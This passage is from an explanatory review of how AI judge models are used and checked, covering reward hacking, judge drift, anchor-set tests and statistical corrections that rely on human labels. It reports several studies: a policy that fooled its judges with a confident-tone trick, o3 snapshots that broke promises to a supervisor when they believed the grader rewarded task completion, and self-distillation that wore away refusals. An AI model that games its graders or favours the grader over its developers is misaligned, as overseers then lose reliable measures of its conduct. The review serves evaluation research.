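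Anyone who had asked for an essay would have seen the problem with these answers immediately, but the gold judge gave them high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy, a small model, just behind OpenAI's o3.

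The usual remedy for a fault in one judge is to use several. Suppose Gans's developer adds a second judge that gives C a score of 0.30 and otherwise roughly agrees with the first. If each answer receives the lower of its two scores, A wins and C is no longer a problem. But a second judge that also overrates a confident tone would change nothing. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, shared a weakness that a small policy found by trial and error.

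Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which combining reward models reduced overoptimisation, though according to the title of one, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A judge kept out of training can at least help detect it. *Rubric Dropout* describes a routine in which, every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to new questions. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, something has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues' policy would have passed a test like this as long as its trick also worked on the second judge, so a developer also needs people to read some of the answers.

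### Asking people about the trained model

Few of these experiments ended by asking people to judge the trained model's answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did so on a small scale, after training a policy on criteria written for each prompt. People compared the policy's answers with the original model's without knowing which was which, and four judge models also compared them.

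| Majority verdict | Trained model better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

The judges exaggerated how often training had made a difference, but they were right about its direction. People who had a preference favoured the trained model about 85% of the time, so training on a proxy can produce an improvement that people recognise. The raters weren't experts, though, and could easily have missed the kind of factual error that increased in the medical runs.

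A developer can also check the judge on answers from partly trained policies instead of ordinary answers. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses from 11 models at various stages of reinforcement learning, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.786 against 0.807, although it tended to underrate harm in some of the settings. This judge only evaluated the models, and a separate one provided the reward, so the good agreement doesn't rule out that the policies exploited weaknesses in the reward judge.

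The same labels could be used to repair the reward model. In Gans's example, about 39 of every 1,000 random pairs from the original chatbot compare C, the one answer that the judge gets wrong, with a different answer. After best-of-64 selection, about 400 would. Fresh labels on the new answers would therefore contain about ten times as much evidence about C. The argument for collecting labels during training is strong, but none of these experiments measured how much doing so helps. The closest figure is AlpacaFarm's five-point advantage for human labels, but those labels were all collected before reinforcement learning began.

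### Models that learn to side with the grader

In all of these cases, the policy could have drifted into the judge's biases without learning that a judge existed. A more capable model can learn that it is being graded and work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows its developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

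Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership values by changing what a model believed about each. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they expect the tester to approve.

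Each copy then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

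The grader's supposed wishes made a difference of 16 percentage points in the earlier snapshot and 78 in the late one. The researchers also ran 14 other coding tests on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Here too, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed wishes over those of users and developers as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. When the invented documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed much less during training.

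Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests for a higher reward. The o3 snapshots lacked the safety training that a released product would normally have, so their results don't show how often users encounter this behaviour.

The remedies for ordinary overoptimisation may not help much with a reward-seeking model. Early stopping and outside judges both depend on a visible fall in quality, and there is none while the grader is right. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training examples may not remove reward-seeking either, because a policy that correctly predicts what each grader will reward gets full marks on every example.

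## How does the proxy itself drift away from people's preferences?

A judge model that matched people's judgements in January may not match them in June, even if nobody has trained a chatbot against it. A company may have replaced the model, a developer may have edited its instructions, raters may have changed their standards, or users may have started asking about other things. Each of these can cause drift, which can widen or narrow the gap between the judge and people. In overoptimisation, by contrast, the chatbot changes while the judge stays the same.

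### A new version of the judge

Developers often switch to a newer version of a judge model without changing anything else. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested how this affects the scores. They gave old and new versions of three open models the same instructions and had them score the same research proposals, which came from papers submitted to machine learning conferences.

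| Change of judge | Average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | up 0.33 | 37% | the average moved |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | down 0.11 (possibly zero) | 39% | the order changed |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | up 0.45 | 59% | nearly all scores became the same |

Part of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, since a judge rarely repeats all its scores exactly. Changing the judge's version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, compared with running the same version twice.

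A developer can correct a shift in the average score by adjusting the scores or the pass mark, but these adjustments can't undo a change in how proposals are ranked. The new Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the old one did, so adding or subtracting a constant would make some scores worse. Even for Qwen, the best straight-line correction accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the changes to individual proposals' scores.

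The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores useless for choosing between them. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's lists had. The model's scores still worked on code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly fixed its scores on proposals.

Replacing the old versions of Qwen and Gemma probably brought the scores closer to the human reviewers' opinions, because both new versions separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly.

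*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured agreement with people more directly, using student essays from Brazil's national exam. Model updates changed both how severely the models marked and how well they agreed with human markers, though the researchers had predicted that only severity would change. Agreement rose when Amazon's Nova 2 Lite replaced Nova Lite and when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, but fell when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 and, slightly, when Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. The result for Llama was unclear. Severity shifted in all five updates, by as much as 133 points, and in opposite directions for the two Sonnet updates. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of an update from the last one, even within a single model family.

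A larger or newer model is not reliably a more accurate judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. The only robust gain in accuracy was from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

Companies also train their models to have a certain character, and a new version may have a different one. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories, and the judge's character shifted the scores. The judges only slightly favoured stories by models of their own character or family. Stories leave a lot of room for taste, so the judge's character may well matter less for answers about drug interactions.

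### Edited instructions

A developer can cause the same kind of shift by changing only the prompt. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter prompt that told it to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower score when torn. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overall scores for a set of summaries fell by 0.23 on average, and only 26% stayed the same. The ranking of the summaries changed much less, with a correlation of 0.84 between the old and new scores. Someone tracking only the average would have seen what looked like a sudden, large drop in the summaries' quality.

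Adding a rule can also change how a judge applies the existing ones. In an example from *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but flagged no violation when it checked the whole rulebook containing that rule.

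These inconsistencies almost always leaned toward leniency, and they became more common as the rulebook grew, for every model tested. A developer who adds ten rules about tone could therefore make the judge apply the medical rule less strictly without changing that rule. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. The comparison shows that the judge contradicts itself, but not which of its two verdicts people would agree with.

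Checking a new rubric on a benchmark may not be enough to catch drift. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that editing a rubric can shift a judge's preferences on other material even when its agreement on the benchmark does not fall.

### People who change their criteria

People also change their standards, sometimes within an hour. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift", a name that came from watching nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known names in tweets and describe each one. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad, and a tool chose the checks that best matched those grades.

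Many of the practitioners added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun as a name. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. They had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by.

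Labels are hard to use as a human standard when the rater's criteria change during grading. If someone grades 200 answers in order, the first fifty may follow different criteria from the last fifty. Some participants went back and changed their earlier grades. Consistent labels can also preserve criteria that the rater has abandoned. Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

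*MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) later found the same behaviour in a medical setting. Six people read 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital intake chatbot and wrote criteria for judging it. They began with what they expected to matter, then revised their lists as they read. They also disagreed from the start. One wanted the chatbot to skip remarks such as "I am sorry you are not feeling well", while two others valued them as empathy.

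The practitioners had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study doesn't show whether their criteria would have settled if they had graded for longer. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs would prompt new changes. That seems right for matters of style. For example, a patient may welcome the advice to see a doctor in one answer about ibuprofen but find it evasive after reading it at the end of thirty. A criterion such as "doesn't recommend a dangerous dose" seems less likely to keep changing, because people can write it down before they have seen any answers.

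These were small studies of people thinking aloud. They are good evidence that criteria drift happens, but they didn't measure how much it lowers a judge's agreement with people.

### New users and new topics

A judge's agreement with people can also fall because the mix of questions changes, even if the judge and people's opinions stay the same. Suppose the judge agrees with patients on 85% of ordinary questions about painkillers but only 65% of questions about drug interactions. If interactions make up a fifth of the questions, overall agreement is 81%. If a news story about kidney damage raises their share to half, overall agreement falls to 75%.

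New users can also make the proxy drift from people's preferences. Narayanan's judge agreed far better with experts than with crowdworkers about the same summaries, so if a chatbot starts out among pharmacists and spreads to the public, its judge could agree with users much less than it did when first measured. This evidence is indirect, because Narayanan compared two groups at one time and didn't follow a changing population.

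A developer can detect this kind of drift by reporting agreement separately for each topic and group of users. Li simulated a mild fall in the quality of a chatbot's answers on one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics did not detect the fall, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

### Judges trained on model output

The last way the proxy can drift is through a closed loop, in which a model trains on its own output or that of related models and then generates the data for the next round of training. The self-judging model in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* comes close to this. Without new human judgements, nothing corrects a small shift away from people's preferences before it carries over into the next round.

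*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) showed that such shifts can become serious as they add up. In self-distillation, a model responds to a prompt with extra text attached, such as feedback, and is then trained to respond the same way without that text. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round.

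The researchers used 20 harmful prompts that Qwen3 14B at first refused or answered safely. A smaller model wrote the extra text while playing a friendly user, either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person. The researchers told it to accept refusals and not press for an answer, and it praised the first refusals for being clear and firm.

The trained model nevertheless became much less safe. It had originally complied with 31% of 440 harmful benchmark requests that weren't in the training set. It complied with up to 64% after training on answers written with the simulated user's text in view, and up to 55% after training on answers written without it. Replacing the simulated user with the word "Excellent" raised the figure to as high as 97%.

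The researchers hypothesize that the extra text slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where refusals begin, and that each round amplifies the change. Their figures come from the stage of training at which the model scored as most harmful on separate validation questions, so they are close to the worst case. Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't have this effect, but training on harmless prompts selected to produce it did.

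The experiment measured the safety of the trained model, not whether a judge agrees with people, so it applies to judge models only by analogy. But a developer who retrains a judge every few months on its own earlier critiques is running a similar loop. If the judge also prefers text from its own model family, every round would push it further in that direction. Each critique could look fine on its own, so reading a sample of them may not reveal the problem.

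### Detecting drift with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of items that people have labelled. The developer has the current judge label these items at intervals and checks whether its agreement with the human labels has changed. Because the items and the human labels stay the same, a real change in agreement must come from the judge or its instructions.

Suppose the developer of the painkiller chatbot has 200 such pairs of answers. The old judge agreed with people on 160 of them, or 80%. After an update, the new judge agrees on 148, or 74%. Item by item, the results are:

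| | New judge agrees with people | New judge disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge agreed with people | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Old judge disagreed | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

A developer might treat the two percentages as if they came from separate samples of 200. Overall agreement is then 308 out of 400, or 0.77, and the test statistic is

z = (0.80 − 0.74) / √(0.77 × 0.23 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.4

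This falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the developer would conclude that the drop could easily be chance. But that test allows for one sample having harder items by chance, which can't happen here because the items are the same.

McNemar's test uses the pairing. The 172 items on which both judges were right or both were wrong contain no evidence about which judge is better, so the test ignores them. Of the 28 that changed, about 14 should have gone each way if the update had made no difference to agreement. Instead, the judge lost 20 and gained 8:

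(20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 144/28 ≈ 5.14

The threshold is 3.84, and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is about 0.02. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few changed items, gives 0.04. The judge has probably got worse, with a 95% interval for the drop of roughly 1 to 11 percentage points.

The developer should also check how many verdicts changed. If the new judge had lost agreement on 20 items and gained it on 20 others, agreement would still be 80% and McNemar's statistic would be zero, but a fifth of the verdicts would be different. Running the old judge twice shows how many verdicts change from noise alone.

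Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Li simulated an extreme but common version, in which the test is repeated whenever a new result comes in, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs where the judge hadn't changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each anchor item it becomes

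new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(g − g₀))

Here g measures how far the judge's score is above the human one on that item, g₀ is the average of g when monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. While the judge stays the same, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the developer checks. On chat answers, Li ran ten bets at once, one for each direction on each of five qualities, so the overall chance of a false alarm was at most 10%. Of 60 runs without drift, 2 gave a false alarm.

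The method is more sensitive when the developer pays for more anchor items and more frequent re-scoring. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, average scores moved by no more than about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchor items, and one re-scored for every five chatbot answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 items, and one re-scored for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. Even the first setup typically needed about 500 chatbot answers after the change, and so about 100 re-scored anchor items, to detect it.

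Anchors also help a developer tell whether lower dashboard scores come from a stricter judge or a worse chatbot. After the change to the stricter prompt, Li's better-funded arrangement correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers when it allowed enough time for the change to show up in the anchors. In a separate simulation with the smaller anchor set, the drop was wrongly attributed to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, an error that could lead a developer to withdraw a chatbot that had not gotten worse.

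Zhang and Yang propose a one-off check, using about 200 calls on 48 anchor items, before a new judge goes into use. It tests first for scores bunched on a single value, then for changes in the items' ranking beyond the usual noise, and treats any remaining difference as a shift in the average score. They set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, but the check also gave sensible diagnoses for two later changes of judge.

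### What an anchor set misses

A judge may treat the items in an anchor set differently from current material. Zhang and Yang chose half of their anchors for being clearly sound or clearly flawed proposals. The anchors overstated how much stricter the new Gemma was, showing a shift of 0.30 standard deviations compared with 0.11 on the wider pool. They understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, showing 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the wider pool.

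New kinds of output are harder still, because the anchors don't contain them. If the painkiller chatbot starts asking about a patient's other medicines before it answers, none of the 200 old pairs will include such a reply. The judge could mark down every such reply for not answering the question, even though patients want them, and its agreement on the anchors would still be 80%.

The anchors also don't reflect changes in what people want. Suppose patients have changed their minds about 20 of the 200 pairs since they labelled them. A judge that perfectly matched their current views would agree with only 90% of the old labels, while one that perfectly matched their old views would agree with all of them. The better judge would then appear to have drifted. Li acknowledges that the method depends on the human labels still being valid, and that the anchors need refreshing from time to time.

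To detect these changes, the developer has to go back to people, and what they label determines what the developer can find out:

| What changed | Judge repeats the old items | People relabel the old items | People and judge both label new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge or its instructions | detects it | misses it | can detect it |
| People's criteria | misses it | detects it | can detect it |
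| The topics or kinds of output | misses it | misses it | can detect it |

A fall in agreement on newly labelled items can reveal drift from any of these causes, but the developer also needs the old items to identify the cause.

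## How many human judgements are still needed, and how should they be used?

A developer can't detect every kind of drift without new human labels, and the minimum number it needs depends on what it wants to know. With a few hundred labels, it can estimate what share of a chatbot's answers patients find helpful, but finding every answer that the judge model got wrong could require labelling all of the answers.

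### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the painkiller chatbot has written 10,000 answers, and a judge model rates 80% of them helpful. Patients label 200 of the answers, chosen at random, and rate 70% helpful. The judge rates 79% of the same 200 helpful, so its figure is 9 points too high on this sample. Subtracting 9 points from 80% gives a corrected figure of 71%.

This is prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023:

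corrected average = judge's average on all items − (judge's average on labelled items − people's average on labelled items)

The same sum can be written as 70 + (80 − 79). The estimate is the patients' average plus one point, because the judge's verdicts suggest the 200 answers were slightly worse than the rest. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the method is right on average at any sample size, however biased the judge is.

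Any one estimate can still be off by chance. How far depends on the judge's individual errors:

| | People say helpful | People say unhelpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict is helpful | 130 | 28 | 158 |
| Judge's verdict is unhelpful | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge's error is +1 on 28 answers, −1 on 10 and zero on the rest. The average error is 0.09 and its variance is 38/200 − 0.09², or 0.182. The standard error of the corrected figure combines this with the much smaller uncertainty in the judge's own average:

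√(0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000 + 0.182 / 200) ≈ 3.04 percentage points

The 200 labels alone have a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or 3.24 points. The developer would need about 227 labels to reduce that to 3.04 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts helped as much as about 27 more human labels would have.

The developer can do better by adding only part of the judge's one-point adjustment, since the judge's verdicts are noisy. With n labels and N verdicts, the best weight is

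λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge))

which comes to 0.57 here. The estimate becomes 70.6%, with a standard error of 2.78 points, and the 200 labels are now worth about 270. If the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with people's, the weight would be zero and the developer would be left with the human average.

Even with the best weight, using the judge may not save money. At Lambert's prices of about a dollar for a human label and up to a cent for a model's, 10,000 verdicts could cost as much as $100, while the roughly 70 human labels they replace would cost about $70. Most of the verdicts are also unnecessary, because 2,000 would make the 200 human labels as useful as about 265. The method makes more sense when human labels are expensive, such as when each one takes an hour of a pharmacist's time.

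A developer who wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus three percentage points would need about 900 human labels without the judge and about 670 with it.

### Why the savings are limited

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can save at best. They assume yes-or-no scores, labelled items drawn at random, and a method that is right on average and uses only the scores, without modelling what each question is about. Under those conditions, no method beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight, and it multiplies the value of the labels by at most

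1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In the painkiller example ρ² is 0.27, so the limit is 1.37. A million verdicts from this judge would never make 200 labels worth more than 274.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it grades. If the judge agrees with the human standard at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

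The reason is that the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the failures it has to find. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 900. At best, the judge catches all 100 failures and wrongly flags 100 correct answers. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead misses 50 failures and wrongly flags 50 correct answers, each label is worth only 1.25. If the judge's accuracy keeps matching the model's as failures become rarer, the best case approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

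A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If humans flag 10% of answers, a judge that flags 10% at random has the right average and agrees with the human standard 82% of the time, but it saves no labels.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the painkiller judge, because it agrees with patients on 81% of answers while only 70% of the answers are helpful. Its correlation with patients' judgements still limits the gain to 37%. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could make each human label worth up to four, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain close to that.

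Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no scores, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models used, and later results look similar. In *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, adding 5,000 judge-labelled samples to 200 human-labelled ones narrowed the interval only from 0.094 to 0.080, about as much as 75 more human labels would have.

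An AI judge can replace more human judgements when checking an answer is much easier than writing it, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. A developer testing its best new model usually has neither advantage, except on tasks such as coding, where running the code shows whether it works.

Skipping the correction is risky, though, even with an accurate judge. Suppose a judge marks other models' answers to true-or-false questions against its own. A model that gets right everything the judge does, and more, loses a mark for each extra correct answer. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge will rank a group of such models in reverse order. More generally, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can misstate a system's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so in the worst case two systems must be more than 30 points apart before their order is certain.

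### When the labelled sample is not random

The 200 patients' labels were a fair check because the developer chose the answers at random. Public leaderboards often select the comparisons that seem most useful instead, such as those between closely matched models, and change the selection as votes arrive. Their rankings also need to be much more precise. In October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots, could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

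*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such votes by dividing each one by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 5% chance therefore counts four times as much as one on a pair with a 20% chance. In simulations, the extended method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. The platform needs less random sampling when the judge is better, but Sargent and colleagues prove that it still needs some unless the judge is perfect.

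A leaderboard's operators know its selection probabilities, but a developer who recruits raters online usually doesn't know how likely each kind of person was to take part, and the raters may be quite unlike the chatbot's users. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines persona ratings with human ratings to address this.

Suppose half the chatbot's users are over 60. The developer invites 200 people to rate answers from 1 to 7, but only 40 of them are over 60, and 20 of those give up before finishing. The 160 younger raters give an average of 6.0 and the 20 older ones 4.0. The plain average of the 180 ratings is 5.8, but weighting the two age groups equally, to match the chatbot's users, gives 5.0.

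The estimator is

θ = (1/N_t) Σ μ(W, P) + (1/N_s) Σ α × (Y − μ(W, P))

The first sum runs over the N_t cases from the target population, here the chatbot's real users and their questions. W is what the developer knows about the person and the content, and P is the rating from a model playing a persona with that person's characteristics. The function μ is a statistical model, trained on the human ratings, that predicts a person's rating from W and P. The persona's rating is used only as an input to this prediction, so the first sum is the average predicted rating among real users.

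The second sum runs over the N_s people invited to rate. Y is a person's actual rating, so Y − μ is the prediction's error. The weight α is zero for people who didn't finish, and for the others it is

α = ω / π

where ω is how much more common such a case is among the users than among the people invited, and π is the chance that such a person finishes. Younger raters get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Older ones get (0.5/0.2)/0.5, or 5.

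Suppose the predictions are 6.0 for younger people and 5.0 for older ones, so they are a point too high for the older group. The first sum gives 5.5. In the second, the younger raters contribute nothing, and the older ones contribute 20 × 5 × (−1) / 200, or −0.5. Adding the two gives an estimate of 5.0, which is correct. Averaging the errors without weights would have given 5.4.

If the predictions had been right, their errors would have averaged zero in each group and the weights wouldn't have mattered. Correct weights compensate for bad predictions, as they did here, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. For the confidence interval to be valid, the error in the predictions multiplied by the error in the weights has to shrink faster than 1/√N_t as the data grow. Either the predictions or the weights can be fairly poor if the other is good, but the proof requires both to improve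 with more data. A useless persona doesn't invalidate the method, though it makes good predictions harder to get.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on 1,000 conversations from PRISM and 300 from DICES, in which people of different backgrounds rated how harmful a chatbot's replies were. They made the raters and conversations in the labelled sample differ from the target population, and removed some ratings to simulate raters dropping out. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average across all the conditions they tried.

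| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the available ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 0% | 1% |
| A recalibrated version of it | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 93% | 86% |

The PRISM column is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings and the researchers made the persona ratings by adding errors to them. DICES has real human ratings, and the interval missed their true average 14% of the time instead of 5%, though it was still far more reliable than the alternatives. When real models supplied the persona ratings for DICES, GPT-5's correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23, and the better personas gave more reliable intervals.

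The method also assumes that similar people judge similar content the same way in both samples. Once the developer has accounted for everything it recorded about them, a 68-year-old who is paid to rate chatbots online has to react to the ibuprofen answer as a 68-year-old patient would. If the developer recorded age and sex but not whether they take water tablets, this assumption could easily fail. It would also fail if people had changed their criteria since the ratings were collected. And if nobody over 80 took part, the developer has no ratings from that age group to give more weight.

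### Changing how the judge scores

All of these methods correct a reported average without changing the judge. A developer with enough labels can instead try to change the judge's scores.

The cheapest way to use human judgements is to adjust the judge's scores afterwards. If the judge's median score is 4 and people's is 3, a 4 becomes a 3, and the other percentiles are matched the same way. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses an anchor set to match a new judge's scores to people's. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a similar method and reports that it narrows the gap between small and large judges, but that its success depends mostly on the dataset.

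These adjustments don't change how the answers are ranked. Correcting for a suspected bias can, but the new ranking may be worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the influence of length from a judge's verdicts on summaries. People had also rated longer summaries higher, with a correlation of 0.79, and the judge became worse at finding the best summaries after this correction.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained judges directly on human labels. They used 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots, each rated from 1 to 5 by three people for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Training left the model unchanged and adjusted only a soft prompt, which is 32 lists of numbers that the model reads before the text as if they were words.

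Agreement with the human ratings rose for all four models on all three qualities. The best of them, Qwen 3.5 9B, overtook GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, neither of which had this training. Much of the gain came from correcting crude mistakes about the scale. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had partly reversed the toxicity scale. For Qwen, replacing a short rubric with the annotators' full guidelines raised agreement on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha) from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training. It makes sense to try that before paying for thousands of labels.

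The soft prompts worked less well on toxicity data from another source, where the best agreement was 0.62. Janusko and colleagues also trained on the rounded average of the three ratings, so an adapted judge imitates the group's average and learns nothing about who disagreed. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) instead adapts a frozen judge to the whole distribution of ratings. That distribution is a rough estimate when each item has only a few raters.

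### Sending some items to people

Another option is to let the judge decide the easy cases and send the rest to people. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues did this successfully, but the developer needs to know which cases are easy. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. When it had no useful information, its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description made the answer almost certain, its confidence was 15, even though its predictions were nearly perfect.

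In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used 500 human-labelled comparisons to find how confident an AI judge had to be for its accepted verdicts to match the human majority at a chosen rate. They measured confidence by prompting the judge five times, each time with five example choices from a different annotator, and averaging the probabilities. Less confident verdicts went to a stronger judge, and if no judge was confident enough, the system gave no verdict.

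On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system decided 56% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of repeated trials. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its choice a probability above 90% decided more comparisons but met the target in only 42% of trials. On a set of general chat questions, imitating individual annotators reduced the error in GPT-4's confidence from 0.217 to 0.095, but using examples with random labels reduced it to 0.113. Most of the benefit apparently came from asking several times with different examples rather than from imitating annotators.

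*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures a judge's confidence by calling it twice, once with each order of the answers, and averaging the probabilities. If the judge gives draft B 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the average is 0.6, and the system treats the verdict as doubtful. To keep errors to 10%, it picks the loosest confidence threshold at which the errors on the labelled comparisons number at least one fewer than 10% of the accepted verdicts. With 150 accepted verdicts, that allows 14 errors. In tests, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to choices among several answers by first drawing up a shortlist.

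These guarantees cover the accepted verdicts as a whole, so an overall error rate of 10% could still include a 40% error rate on questions about water tablets. The guarantees also hold only if new items resemble the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues guarantee the error rate on average over possible sets of labelled items. Jung and colleagues give the stricter guarantee that most individual sets will produce a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit.

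An uncertain verdict doesn't always need a human label. If patients are evenly split between two drafts and the judge predicts an even split, more labels won't change the answer. Lail's method instead tries to find items where the judge is uncertain because it lacks evidence. It treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 80% of patients will find an answer helpful, and this prediction counts as five labels. If two of five real patients then call the answer helpful, the estimate becomes (4 + 2)/10, or 60%. The more evidence an item already has, the less it needs another label.

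Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. For the same number of expert labels, it removed 83% more error than choosing the items with the most uncertain predictions. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, so a developer may not need the more complicated method.

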